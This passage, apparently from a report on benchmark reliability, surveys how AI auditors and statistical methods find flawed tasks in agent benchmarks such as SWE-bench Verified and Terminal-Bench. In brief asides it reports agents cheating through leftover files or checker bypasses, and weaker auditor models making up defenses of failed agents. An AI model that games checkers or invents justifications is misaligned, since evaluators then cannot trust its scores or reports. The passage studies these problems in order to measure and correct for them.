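An AI model can also do the reviewing, cheaply enough to cover every task. In May 2026, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues introduced a system called Auto Benchmark Audit in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*. They put its cost at roughly $0.60 per task, or $200 to $400 for a benchmark of 500 tasks.

Benchmarks store their tasks in very different ways, so the system first runs an evidence collector, an AI agent that downloads the benchmark's code and data and makes a standard record for each task. The record contains the instructions and the locations of the tests, reference solution and environment. A second agent, the auditor, then examines each task in a fresh session. In most of the study, the auditor was Claude Opus 4.7 running in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and it could search files and run commands.

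The auditor works in one of two modes. In static mode, it sees only the task's materials. In trajectory mode, it also reads records of agents attempting the task, along with the test results. These records can expose problems that appear only when the task is run, such as a website that no longer responds.

For each problem, the auditor records whether it lies in the instructions, the environment or the evaluation, and gives the supporting files and a suggested fix. It also grades severity by imagining five experienced developers who have only the prompt, and asking whether most of them could reliably produce a solution that the tests accept:

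| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The prompt is sufficient and the tests are fair |
| 1 (minor) | A competent developer can work out what the tests want, but only with effort, and some will choose a reasonable alternative that fails |
| 2 (major) | Expertise can't make up for the missing or misleading information, or the tests are too narrow, too broad or aimed at something else |

A task that is merely difficult gets a 0, as long as developers would understand what it asks for.

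One of the major findings concerns a Terminal-Bench task in which the agent installs Windows 3.11 on a simulated computer and sets it up to accept keyboard input from other programs. The simulator, QEMU, offers several ways to do this, but the test checks only for a connection at `/tmp/qemu-monitor.sock`, which is not given in the prompt. The auditor pointed out that the reference solution uses this path and suggested either naming it in the prompt or having the test look for any working connection.

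### Results of Auto Benchmark Audit

Wang and colleagues ran the static audit on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, many of which have nothing to do with agents. It found major issues in 25.7% of the tasks and only minor ones in another 15.1%. The share with major issues was 20.6% for benchmarks of agents and tool use and 14.1% for coding. It was lowest in mathematics, at 13.2%, and above 40% for medical and safety benchmarks. The individual benchmarks vary even more:

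| Benchmark | Tasks | Major issues | Minor issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, telecom tasks | 114 | 0% | 4% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 4% | 7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 89 | 6% | 21% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 | 12% | 19% |
| OSWorld-Verified | 369 | 16% | 20% |
| Toolathlon | 108 | 41% | 44% |

These shares don't show how far the ceilings fall below 100%, because they include false accepts and the auditor's own mistakes.

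Wang and colleagues compared the two modes on eight benchmarks. The share of tasks found to have major issues was on average 8.5 percentage points higher in trajectory mode than in static mode. Only about half of the major findings in trajectory mode were also major in static mode, so the audit's results depend heavily on what evidence the auditor has.

They also recalculated public scores after removing the tasks that trajectory mode had flagged. On average, this raised scores by 9.9 points on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The leading agents' scores changed as follows:

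| | All tasks | Without major issues | Without major or minor issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified: Sonar Foundation Agent with Claude 4.5 Opus | 79.2% | 84.1% | 90.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0: Codex with GPT-5.5 | 82.2% | 87.7% | 90.8% |

The top three agents on SWE-bench Verified kept their places, but some others moved by as many as eight.

The Sonar agent failed 104 of the 500 tasks, and its score could have risen from 79.2% to 90.8% only if at least 64 of those failures were on flagged tasks. If the auditor is right, flaws may explain most of this agent's failures. But removing tasks that are merely hard would also raise scores, and in trajectory mode the auditor can see which runs failed, so it may be more likely to flag those tasks. Wang and colleagues checked for this by counting flags on tasks that the agent had passed. On most of the benchmarks, trajectory mode flagged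 about as many of these tasks as static mode did, or more. This suggests that the auditor isn't simply flagging tasks because the agent failed them, though failure could still influence some flags.

### How many known flaws AI auditors find

Terminal-Bench's maintainers provided a better check when they proposed fixes to 22 tasks without seeing the audit. Wang and colleagues identified 21 issues in 18 of these tasks. The changes to the other four only raised resource limits or repaired reference solutions. The trajectory audit, this time with Claude Opus 4.6, found 14 of the 21 issues (67% recall), or 17 counting near matches. One issue it missed was leftover files that let agents cheat.

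Precision, the share of findings that are correct, is harder to measure. The audit produced 24 findings on the tasks that the maintainers had changed, and the 14 matches give a precision of 58%. This is probably too low, because the maintainers didn't list every flaw. When people checked major findings, they fully agreed with 73% of 56 from static audits of 12 benchmarks and 92% of 25 from the trajectory audit of SWE-bench Verified. The auditor also flagged pylint-4551 and sympy-18199, the two tasks that OpenAI had criticized. It didn't search the web, but it might have learned about them in training.

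A simpler system can find many of the same problems. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) present BenchGuard, which gives a model the instructions, reference solution, evaluation script and environment settings in a single prompt and asks it to find contradictions. They tested it on 50 tasks from BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark. Experts had already corrected 24 issues in these tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 found 13 of them (54%). Auto Benchmark Audit later found 15 of the 24 with the same model.

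Five models together found 20 of the 24 issues, or 83%, for less than $15. If they had missed issues independently, they should have found about 95%, so they probably tend to miss the same ones. They also produced 383 findings. Tu and colleagues examined the 272 that didn't match an expert's correction and considered only 24 of them strong, and those 24 covered five distinct problems. Pooling the models thus works like the any-flag rule for human reviewers. But an unmatched finding can still be correct. In one task, the reference program removes two samples that the instructions never mention. All five models noticed this, but the experts had not corrected it.

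Task Verification Bench tests AI auditors on defects that benchmark makers have acknowledged by releasing corrected versions. *Can LLMs Detect Benchmark Defects?* reports that GPT-5.4, running in OpenAI's Codex software, correctly identified the cause of 35% to 60% of the defects, depending on the set of SWE-bench or Terminal-Bench tasks. Counting every flag on a defective task as a success, whatever reason the model gave, would overstate recall by up to 54 percentage points. When GPT-5.4 could run the tests, it tended to mistake failures caused by the benchmark for errors in its own code, though Gemini was less prone to this.

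Weaker models can have the opposite bias. Hu, Shukla and Huang, in *Verifying the Verifiers*, describe AutoTriage, which investigates failed runs and classifies each as the fault of the agent or the task. The best version, which used GPT-5.2 Codex and could run code, agreed with human labels at κ = 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Two people agreed with each other at κ = 0.93. Weaker models attributed failures to the task too often and produced plausible but made-up defenses of the agent. The human labels cover only 158 cases from two benchmarks, according to another version of *Verifying the Verifiers*. Because AutoTriage starts from failures, it has the same gaps as any other audit of failed tasks.

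### Correcting the flagged share

The share of tasks that an auditor flags includes false alarms and leaves out the flaws that the auditor missed. Let f be that share, q the true flaw rate, s the auditor's sensitivity and t its specificity. The auditor correctly flags a share qs of all tasks and wrongly flags (1 − q)(1 − t), so

f = qs + (1 − q)(1 − t)

Solving for q gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, the same formula that Lee and colleagues applied to judge models:

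q = (f + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)

Suppose an auditor flags 24% of a benchmark's tasks and has a sensitivity of 0.67, like the recall of Auto Benchmark Audit on the maintainers' fixes. The result then depends heavily on specificity:

| Specificity | Corrected flaw rate |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 36% |
| 0.95 | 31% |
| 0.90 | 25% |
| 0.85 | 17% |
| 0.80 | 9% |
| 0.76 | 0% |

At a specificity of 0.76, false alarms alone would account for every flag, and anything lower gives an impossible, negative flaw rate.

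Specificity matters so much because most tasks are sound, and even a low rate of false alarms among them can produce many false flags. Dobi and colleagues describe an extreme case in which one post in a thousand breaks a rule and the model wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others, so about half of its flags are false.

Unfortunately, studies of AI auditors tend to report recall and precision instead of specificity. Precision can be used directly, since the share of tasks correctly flagged is both f times the precision and q times s. Therefore

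q = f × precision / s

With 24% of tasks flagged, a precision of 73% and a sensitivity of 0.67, the flaw rate is 26%, which implies a specificity of about 0.91. To measure precision, people only need to check a random sample of the flags on that benchmark. If an auditor flags flawed tasks more often than sound ones, its false alarm rate can't exceed the share of all tasks it flags, so its specificity is at least one minus that share. The static audit found major issues in 4.2% of SWE-bench Verified, so its specificity for major issues there should be at least about 96%.

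All the quantities must use the same definition of a correct flag. If f counts every flagged task, sensitivity must also count flawed tasks that the auditor flagged for the wrong reason. Suppose the auditor identifies the right cause in 67% of flawed tasks but flags 80% of them. At a specificity of 0.9, the correct estimate of the share of flawed tasks is then 20%, rather than the 25% obtained with a sensitivity of 67%. Flags for the wrong reason also suggest that the auditor finds something to criticize in many sound tasks.

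Sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates, and errors in them carry over into the result. Choi and colleagues give an approximate variance for the corrected estimate. If the auditor reviews M tasks, and we measure its sensitivity on n₁ flawed tasks and its specificity on n₀ sound ones, the variance is

[f(1 − f)/M + q²s(1 − s)/n₁ + (1 − q)²t(1 − t)/n₀] / (s + t − 1)²

With 500 audited tasks, 21 tasks known to be flawed, 50 known to be sound and a specificity of 0.9, the standard error is about 8 points. The estimate of 25% has a 95% interval from roughly 9% to 40%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 71 tasks with known status, so auditing more tasks would hardly narrow the interval.

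### Estimating how many flaws nobody found

Capture–recapture estimates the number of undiscovered flaws without using known error rates. Biologists developed the method to count animals. They catch, mark and release some fish, then later catch another batch. If two-thirds of the marked fish turn up in the second batch, that batch probably contains about two-thirds of all the fish.

For benchmarks, two independent audits take the place of the two catches. If they find n₁ and n₂ issues, with m in common, the estimated total is

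N = n₁n₂ / m

On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the maintainers found 21 issues. Auto Benchmark Audit made 24 findings on the tasks the maintainers had changed, and 14 of them matched the maintainers' issues. The estimated total is 21 × 24 / 14, or 36 issues. Together the two found 31, so about five would remain undiscovered.

The formula counts every unmatched finding as a real flaw that the maintainers missed, so false alarms raise the estimate. If four of the ten unmatched findings are wrong, the estimate falls to 30, and if all ten are wrong, it falls to 21. Counting the three near matches as matches also lowers the estimate to 30.

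Shared blind spots have the opposite effect. Suppose a benchmark has 60 issues, of which 20 are obvious and 40 subtle, and each of two audits finds 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. Each audit would find about 22 issues, and about 17 of these would be found by both. The estimated total would be about 29, less than half the true number. Something similar may well have happened on Terminal-Bench. Users' complaints about failed runs could have guided the maintainers, and the AI auditor read records of agents' runs, so both would more easily find issues that cause visible failures.

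The estimate of 36 also covers only the tasks the maintainers changed. Wang and colleagues list 11 other tasks that the audit flagged, with at least 15 more findings. Including these gives 21 × 39 / 14, or about 59 issues in the whole benchmark. People checked 11 of the additional findings and fully agreed with eight. If the same share of all unmatched findings is correct, the estimate drops to 48.

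The ceiling depends more on the number of flawed tasks than on the number of issues. The maintainers found issues in 18 tasks. The audit found the same issues in 12 of those tasks and flagged 11 others, for 23 in total, which gives an estimate of 18 × 23 / 12, or about 35 of the 89 tasks. Counting near matches lowers the estimate to 31. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) found defects in 28 tasks, which is close to these estimates, although its audit may have drawn on the same fixes.

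### Using an auditor's error rates on another benchmark

An auditor's sensitivity and specificity depend on the benchmark as well as the auditor. With Claude Opus 4.6, BenchGuard found 83% of the known defects in ScienceAgentBench, a benchmark of scientific data analysis, but only 54% of those in BIXBench. Part of the gap comes from how the defects were first found. BenchGuard itself had found the 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench, and the benchmark's makers then confirmed them, whereas human experts had found those in BIXBench independently. In general, an auditor will probably miss a larger share of the flaws that nobody has noticed yet than of the known ones.

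An auditor's error rates can also vary with the kind of material. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis of three AI judges that graded web agents' runs. The judges recognized 84% to 88% of the successes on the shortest third of the runs, but only 18% to 48% on the longest third. The comparison doesn't prove that length caused the drop, but error rates measured on short runs would have been wrong for long ones. An AI auditor could have similar trouble with benchmarks whose tasks involve more files or longer records.

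Ameur and colleagues also derive the error that results from using the wrong rates. In terms of flawed tasks, if an auditor has rates s₀ and t₀ on the old benchmark and s and t on the new one, the corrected flaw rate will be off by

[q(s − s₀) + (1 − q)(t₀ − t)] / (s₀ + t₀ − 1)

Suppose the old sensitivity is 0.67, the old specificity is 0.9, and 20% of the new benchmark's tasks are flawed. If sensitivity drops to 0.5 on the new benchmark, correcting with the old rates will give an estimate of 14% flawed tasks. If specificity drops to 0.8 instead, the estimate will be 34%. Asking the same model several times and taking the majority verdict may make the error larger or smaller, because repetition reinforces consistent mistakes as well as correct judgments.

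The safest solution is to have people review a random sample of tasks from the new benchmark. Dobi and colleagues do something equivalent at Pinterest, measuring the labeling model's error rates on posts drawn by the same random method as the main sample.

The AI's verdicts are still useful in such a review. Suppose the AI flags 24% of 500 tasks, and people review 100 tasks chosen at random. They find five sound tasks that the AI flagged and three flawed ones that it missed. The AI therefore overcounted flawed tasks by two per 100, so the corrected flaw rate is 22%. The standard error is about 2.5 points, compared with 3.7 if the reviewers had ignored the AI's verdicts. If the human reviewers are right, this estimate is unbiased however inaccurate the AI is. In Ameur and colleagues' simulations of four agents, a more elaborate version of this method kept the average error below 0.3 points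 for every agent, while correcting with borrowed error rates was off by as much as 24.5 points.

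## Finding flawed tasks from test runs and models' results

Some flaws can be found without reading the task. The cheapest check is to submit the reference solution, which should always pass, and an empty solution, which should always fail. If the reference solution fails, either the checker is rejecting a valid solution or the reference solution is broken. If the empty solution passes, the checker has made a false accept, as happens on many of τ-bench's airline tasks. Neither submission requires an AI model, so the check costs little more than computer time.

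### Repeated runs of the reference solution

A reference solution that passed when the benchmark's makers tested it may still fail on another machine. *Before You Score the Model, Score the Benchmark* (Centre for Software Excellence, 2026) reports that when engineers submitted the 500 reference solutions for SWE-bench Verified, 454 passed in their first setup. After they downloaded the official environments again, 481 passed. Their company's network settings caused some of the remaining failures, so they moved to machines outside the network and ran every solution ten times. There, 491 passed all ten runs, two passed nine, and seven never passed.

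An agent that submitted the reference solutions would thus have scored 91%, 96% or 98.6%, depending on the setup. These figures are rough upper limits on the noise ceiling in each setup, because a valid solution that differs from the reference is usually less likely to pass.

The engineers had more trouble with FeatBench, which has 156 tasks about adding features to Python projects. With the original software, the reference solutions passed only 37% of the time on average. Repairs to the environments raised this to 83%, and GPT-5's score rose from 21.8% to 41.0%. Even then, only 66 tasks passed in all 20 runs, so most tasks were unstable. After the engineers moved to different evaluation software, fixed more problems and dropped one task, the reference solutions passed 99.8% of the time.

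A test is flaky if it can both pass and fail on the same code. A test that fails one run in ten has a 35% chance of passing ten runs in a row, and it takes 29 runs to be 95% sure of seeing it fail. *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (2025) describes an earlier project that ran each test suite 10,000 times to find flaky tests. Estimating the ceiling takes far fewer runs, because a task that fails a valid solution once in a hundred runs lowers the ceiling by only a hundredth of a task. But small risks add up when a task has many tests. If a task has 52 tests, about the median in SWE-bench, and each fails independently once in a thousand runs, a valid solution will fail about 5% of the time.

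Checkers that measure speed are especially sensitive to the machine. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, reran 740 reference solutions from three benchmarks that ask agents to make programs faster. They used four types of machine, with three rounds on each, and counted the solutions that held up in all 12 runs:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Always faster than the old code | Always meets the benchmark's own rule for including tasks |
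|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 91 | 39 |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 48 | 11 |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 470 | 411 |

SWE-Perf's timings were no noisier than the others, but its reference solutions save almost no time. The median change in running time was 0.03%, while results for the same task typically varied by about 1.4 percentage points. A pass on many SWE-Perf tasks could therefore be luck. These counts of tasks that break the inclusion rule aren't noise ceilings, though, because such a task doesn't necessarily reject valid work.

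An auditor can't find tasks like pylint-4551 from reference and empty runs, because its tests require a function name that the issue never mentions. The reference solution passes because it uses that name, and an empty solution fails. To find such a task without reading it, the auditor needs to look at which models pass it.

### The ceiling of a single task

Item response theory is a set of statistical methods for exams such as the SAT. It estimates the ability of each test-taker and the properties of each question from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In its four-parameter form, the chance that an agent passes a task is

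P = c + (d − c)·σ(a(θ − b))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) rises from 0 to 1 as x increases. The other symbols are:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ | The agent's ability, which is the same for every task |
| b | The task's difficulty |
| a | Discrimination, or how sharply the chance of passing changes with ability near b |
| c | The lower limit, the chance that a very weak agent passes |
| d | The upper limit, the chance that an arbitrarily strong agent passes |

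As θ increases, σ approaches 1 and P approaches c + (d − c) = d, so d is the ceiling on any agent's chance of passing that task. If an arbitrarily strong agent behaves like the ideal agent, d equals the αᵢ defined earlier, and the average of d over all tasks is the noise ceiling.

Here are the chances of passing three invented tasks, all with a = 2 and c = 0. The sound task is hard, with b = 3 and d = 1. The ambiguous task has two equally good readings, with b = 0 and d = 0.5.

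| Ability | Hard but sound | Ambiguous | Impossible (d = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 25% | 0% |
| 1 | 2% | 44% | 0% |
| 2 | 12% | 49% | 0% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 4 | 88% | 50% | 0% |

Agents with abilities up to 2 are enough to show that the success rate on the ambiguous task levels off at about half. But if no agent has an ability above 1, the results for the hard task and the impossible one look almost the same.

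Many studies use a simpler curve that leaves out the upper limit. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, fitted P = σ(θ − b) to agents' results on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and GSO. The model predicts well which tasks an agent will pass, but it gives every task a ceiling of 100%, so a broken task appears very difficult. In the main analysis, Ge and colleagues reduced each agent's repeated attempts at a Terminal-Bench task to one majority result, which hides whether the agent passed every time or only about half the time.

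### Finding wrong labels from models' answers

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) used the upper limit to look for questions with wrong official answers, or labels. The idea goes back at least to 2021, when Rodriguez and colleagues used d as a "feasibility" score to filter out unsolvable questions.

Another method from 2021, confident learning, needs a classifier instead of a group of models. Suppose photos are labeled "cat" or "dog". For each photo, a classifier that wasn't trained on it estimates the probability that it shows a dog. The threshold is the average of these probabilities over the photos labeled "dog", and any photo labeled "cat" with a probability above the threshold is probably mislabeled. Northcutt and colleagues used confident learning to find wrong labels in ten popular test sets. The method is hard to apply to agentic benchmarks,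 because a program or a finished spreadsheet isn't one of a few fixed classes.

A simpler screen is to correlate models' results on each question with their total scores. Better models should do better on a sound question, so a negative correlation is suspicious. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) applied this and two related measures to nine benchmarks. Experts confirmed flaws in up to 84% of the flagged questions. But a valid question can also have a negative correlation if it requires a skill that otherwise strong models lack.

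Land and Bikel collected answers from 114 models to 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks. Four of these ask which of several responses is best, and the other three are multiple-choice tests of knowledge or mathematics. None is agentic. Land and Bikel first estimated the models' abilities from questions on which the better models did better. Keeping those abilities fixed, they then fitted each question's curve twice, once with d forced to 1 and once with d forced to 0. Their indicator is the difference in fit:

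Δℓ = ℓ(d = 0) − ℓ(d = 1)

Here ℓ is the average log-likelihood per model, which is closer to zero when the curve fits better. The curve can only rise or stay flat when d = 1, and can only fall or stay flat when d = 0. A positive Δℓ therefore means stronger models are less likely to agree with the label.

Suppose the five weakest of ten models agree with a label and the five strongest don't. A steeply falling curve fits almost perfectly, so its ℓ is near 0. A curve that can't fall fits best when it is flat at 50%, which gives an ℓ of ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The difference, Δℓ, is about 0.69. If the five strongest agree and the five weakest don't, Δℓ is about −0.69.

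Ranking questions by d itself works less well. In the free fit, about two-thirds of the questions had a d above 0.999, and the fitting procedure sometimes settled on a misleading value. One question with a wrong label got a d of 0.73, although its Δℓ was positive.

Of the 200 questions with the highest Δℓ, 95% had wrong labels, leaving out those where either answer was defensible. A much simpler ranking, by how many of the ten strongest models disagreed with the label, reached 91.5%. GPT-5.4 decided which labels were wrong after reading arguments from strong models on both sides, so its verdicts may share those models' mistakes. Land and Bikel reviewed the highest-ranked questions by hand and found that GPT-5.4 sometimes defended a label when either answer was acceptable. Removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 models hardly changed the ranking.

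An indicator whose flags are mostly correct can still miss many bad labels. The indicator was positive for 874 questions, and about 81% of these, or roughly 710, had wrong or debatable labels. Only 3% of the other questions did, but there were about 18,300 of them, so they contained roughly another 550. The indicator found a little over half of the bad labels, so counting its flags would not give a good estimate of the flaw rate.

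### Applying the method to agent benchmarks

The indicator needs results from many models. Land and Bikel measured how its precision among the top 100 questions fell as they removed models:

| Models | Precision |
|---|---|
| 114 | 98% |
| 57 | 97% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 15 | 85% |
| 7 | 71% |

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* covers 89 tasks and only seven test-takers. Having so few tasks also makes the estimates of ability much less precise than Land and Bikel's.

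More results would help, but Ge and colleagues note that many major agent benchmarks have no public results for individual tasks. They put the cost of an average run on SWE-bench Verified at $350 to $500, so testing 114 agents would cost about $40,000 to $57,000. A long leaderboard may also contain fewer independent results than it seems to, because many agents are the same language model in different software. For this reason, Land and Bikel excluded models whose results were too similar.

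A less obvious problem is that agents can seldom pass by guessing. On a mislabeled two-option question, a weak model agrees with the label about half the time and a strong one almost never does, so the curve falls as ability rises and Δℓ is positive. On a task like pylint-4551, weak agents fail because they can't fix the bug, and strong ones fail because they don't guess the function name. A flat curve at zero fits these results equally well whether d is 0 or 1, so Δℓ is about zero and the indicator misses the flaw.

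The indicator could still find tasks that reward a mistake. In the OpenLibrary task, for example, an agent that follows the prompt exactly will fail, while a careless one might pass. If careful agents tend to be stronger, the curve will fall.

For an ambiguous task, an auditor would have to estimate d. If ten agents strong enough to solve the task each try it once and five pass, the estimate is 50% with a standard error of 16 percentage points. Repeated runs of the same agent help only if its reading of the task varies between runs. Models that have memorized the original fix can raise the estimate of d.

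### Tasks that every agent fails

If every agent fails a task, the results don't show whether the task is hard or broken. Suppose all agents fail 20 of a benchmark's 100 tasks and the other 80 are sound. The ceiling could then be anywhere from 80% to 100%.

On the benchmarks that Land and Bikel studied, unanimous failure was a strong sign of a bad label. They left such questions out of the fit and inspected them separately. Every model except the reward models, which are trained to score responses, disagreed with the label on 27 questions. The label was wrong on 22 of these and debatable on the other five. Most of the questions had only two options, and more than 100 models are unlikely to all choose the wrong one by chance. Unanimous failure is much less surprising on an agentic benchmark, because an agent that can't solve a task will normally fail it.

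Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, tried to separate hard tasks from broken ones in the development records of Terminal-Bench 3. The records cover 639 scored tasks and 28,801 runs. Besides ordinary attempts, they include runs of the reference solution, runs of an empty solution, and runs in which the agent was free to cheat. On 125 tasks, no agent had passed honestly. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues applied these rules in order and stopped at the first that fit:

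| Group | Rule | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Broken reference | The reference solution fails | 14 |
| Infrastructure | At least half of the ordinary failures come from the infrastructure | 8 |
| Passable only by cheating | A saved file proves that an agent can bypass the checker | 4 |
| Unsolved | There is at least one reference run, and all of them pass | 78 |
| Unresolved | The remaining tasks, which have too little evidence | 21 |

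The tasks iron-codex and pipeline-tied-weights both have a pass rate of 0%. In iron-codex, one of the 78 unsolved tasks, agents failed 33 times, often after long attempts, but the reference solution passed. In pipeline-tied-weights, all 18 attempts ended in infrastructure failures before the agent had done any real work.

The 14 tasks with broken references and the eight with infrastructure failures may well lower the ceiling. The four that agents can pass only by cheating don't necessarily lower it, because a checker that is open to cheating can still accept valid work. These counts don't give a flaw rate for the finished benchmark, since the records include proposals the maintainers rejected.

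The 78 unsolved tasks may not be sound either. Of these, 53 had only one reference run. More importantly, a task like pylint-4551 would be in this group if no agent guessed the function name, because its reference solution passes and its infrastructure works. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues say that the label doesn't prove that a task is truly hard or that its checker accepts every valid solution.

Models often pass flawed tasks some of the time, too. Among the rejected proposals, ambiguous tasks had an average pass rate of 17%, and broken or unpredictable ones had 18%. These categories are approximate because an AI model assigned the reasons for rejection, but a low pass rate still can't distinguish these problems from real difficulty.

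### When strong models make the same mistake

Land and Bikel's method assumes that when strong models disagree with a label, the label is probably wrong. This assumption is less reliable the more often strong models make the same mistake. Suppose 5% of a benchmark's labels are wrong, and ten strong models unanimously reject 90% of the wrong ones. If they also unanimously reject 1% of the correct labels, 83% of the labels they reject are wrong, but that share falls to 49% if they reject 5% of the correct labels.

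Models often make the same mistakes, so they can all reject a correct label. This would almost never happen with ten models that each independently rejected 10% of the correct labels. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) compared three models on 1,500 questions about images. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 64% to 74% of cases, compared with 26% to 27% when the questions were shuffled. For 134 questions, all the models with usable answers agreed on an option other than the official answer, and the paper sensibly treats these only as candidates for human review. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

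Stronger models seem to make more similar mistakes, which is a difficulty for a method that depends on the strongest models' judgment. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree more often on wrong answers, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that mistakes become more similar as capability rises.

Using models from different companies helps less than one might hope. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their mistakes have a correlation ρ, they both accept the same false claim with probability

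p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 20% of false claims, both will accept 4% of the claims when their mistakes are independent and 9.8% when the correlation between their mistakes (ρ) is 0.36. Lowering ρ to 0.26 reduces the overlap only to 8.2%. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) found this drop in ρ for pairs of models from different families, using one method of reading judgments from the models' internal activity. In the study, the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, it rose slightly.

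Land and Bikel's data include possible examples of shared mistakes. GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult science questions that two other experts also had to answer correctly, so Land and Bikel assumed that its labels were right. But Δℓ was positive for six of its 165 questions, one of which was among the top 200. On these questions, weaker models answered almost at random, while stronger ones tended to choose the same plausible wrong answer. Some of the six labels may be wrong, but the models' answers can't show whether they are. A wrong label can also go undetected if models have learned to give it as their answer, and Land and Bikel found one model that agreed with flagged labels suspiciously often.

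The assumption is even weaker on agentic benchmarks. If an auditor had treated every task that all agents failed as broken, up to 78 of the 125 Terminal-Bench tasks could have been false alarms. The agents may all lack the same skill or overlook the same requirement in the prompt. A person or an AI auditor can read the failed solutions and check whether the prompt rules them out.

Lue Chee Lip and colleagues also propose an experiment, not yet run, that would add hints one at a time while keeping the task, agent and checker the same. For example, if agents could solve pylint-4551 once they knew the function's name, they probably failed originally because of missing information. If they needed most of the solution explained, the task would more likely be hard.

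## What audits of agent benchmarks have found

OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and SWE-bench Pro in July. About 16% of all tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 27% to 34% of those in SWE-bench Pro were found to be flawed. The headline figures were 59.4% for SWE-bench Verified and about 30% for SWE-bench Pro, but the 59.4% is a share of only the audited tasks, which were ones that one model had trouble with.

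### SWE-bench Verified

For the first audit, at least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each of the 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently. If any of them flagged a problem, another team checked it. OpenAI counted a task as flawed if problems in its tests or description made it extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable person or model. There were 82 such tasks:

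| Main problem | Share of the 138 | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that require particular implementation details | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests of functionality that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |

These 82 tasks are 16.4% of the 500. If valid work on them never passes, and valid work on the other 418 always does, the noise ceiling is 83.6%. The first two groups clearly cause false rejects. The other seven tasks may not, in which case the ceiling would be 85%.

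The assumption about the other tasks seems nearly right, although nobody in this audit looked at the 362 tasks that o3 solved consistently. Aggarwal and Hu used AI judges to look for overly strict tests and flagged only 5% of the tasks that at least 90% of leading agents solve. If the same share holds for the 362, about 18 of them have such tests. But agents nearly always pass these tasks, so the strict tests would lower the ceiling by less than half a point.

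The assumption that valid work on the 82 tasks never passes is weaker. An "extremely difficult" task can still be passed, and GPT-5.2 passed 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, though OpenAI attributes this to contamination.

### Epoch AI's lower estimate

In June 2025, Brand and Denain had estimated for Epoch AI, a research organization, that only 5% to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified were flawed. They found 85 tasks that none of the top five submissions on the leaderboard had solved, checked 40 of them for unclear descriptions and overly strict tests, and judged 14 (35%) invalid. Applying that rate to all 85 tasks gives about 6% of the benchmark, and including the tasks that only one or two of the five submissions had solved raises this to 10%. The lower figure of 5% reflects a more lenient standard, which assumes that a developer who knows the project's conventions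 could work out more of the missing details.

The two audits differ more in the share of suspect tasks counted as flawed than in which tasks were suspect. An overall rate of 10% means 50 flawed tasks. At Brand and Denain's rate of 35% among suspect tasks, those 50 must come from a group of about 143, close to OpenAI's 138. Applying the same 35% to OpenAI's group would give 48 flawed tasks, or 9.7% of the benchmark, instead of 82.

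Chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference. With 14 invalid tasks out of 40, a 95% interval for the rate runs from about 22% to 50%, which excludes 59.4%. A difference in strictness doesn't seem to explain it either, since Brand and Denain say they applied a very strict standard to get an upper bound. For example, they counted a task as invalid because its description mentioned a failure with negative hours but its tests also covered negative minutes.

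The more likely explanation is the amount of review. If OpenAI's figure is right, Brand and Denain missed about four in ten flaws, which is plausible for a small team reading unfamiliar code. Six engineers have more chances to notice a hidden requirement, but also to raise a false alarm, so OpenAI's figure depends on how well the second team filtered the flags. That team knew someone had already found fault with the task, and OpenAI doesn't report how often the team disagreed.

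Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" but still cites the estimate of 5% to 10%. Agents in another evaluation had solved 11 of the 16 tasks that Epoch AI leaves out, so most of those tasks work in at least one setup.

### An estimate from all 500 tasks

Aggarwal and Hu ran their judges on the whole benchmark and flagged 117 tasks, or 23%, counting only flaws that cause false rejects. On tasks with known status, the judges caught 89% of the overly strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. Correcting for these error rates leaves the estimate at about 23%. The 4% may be too low for the whole benchmark, though, because nearly every leading agent solves the sound tasks used in the test. If the judges tend to mistake difficulty for strictness, they will wrongly flag more of the hard tasks, and the corrected estimate should be lower.

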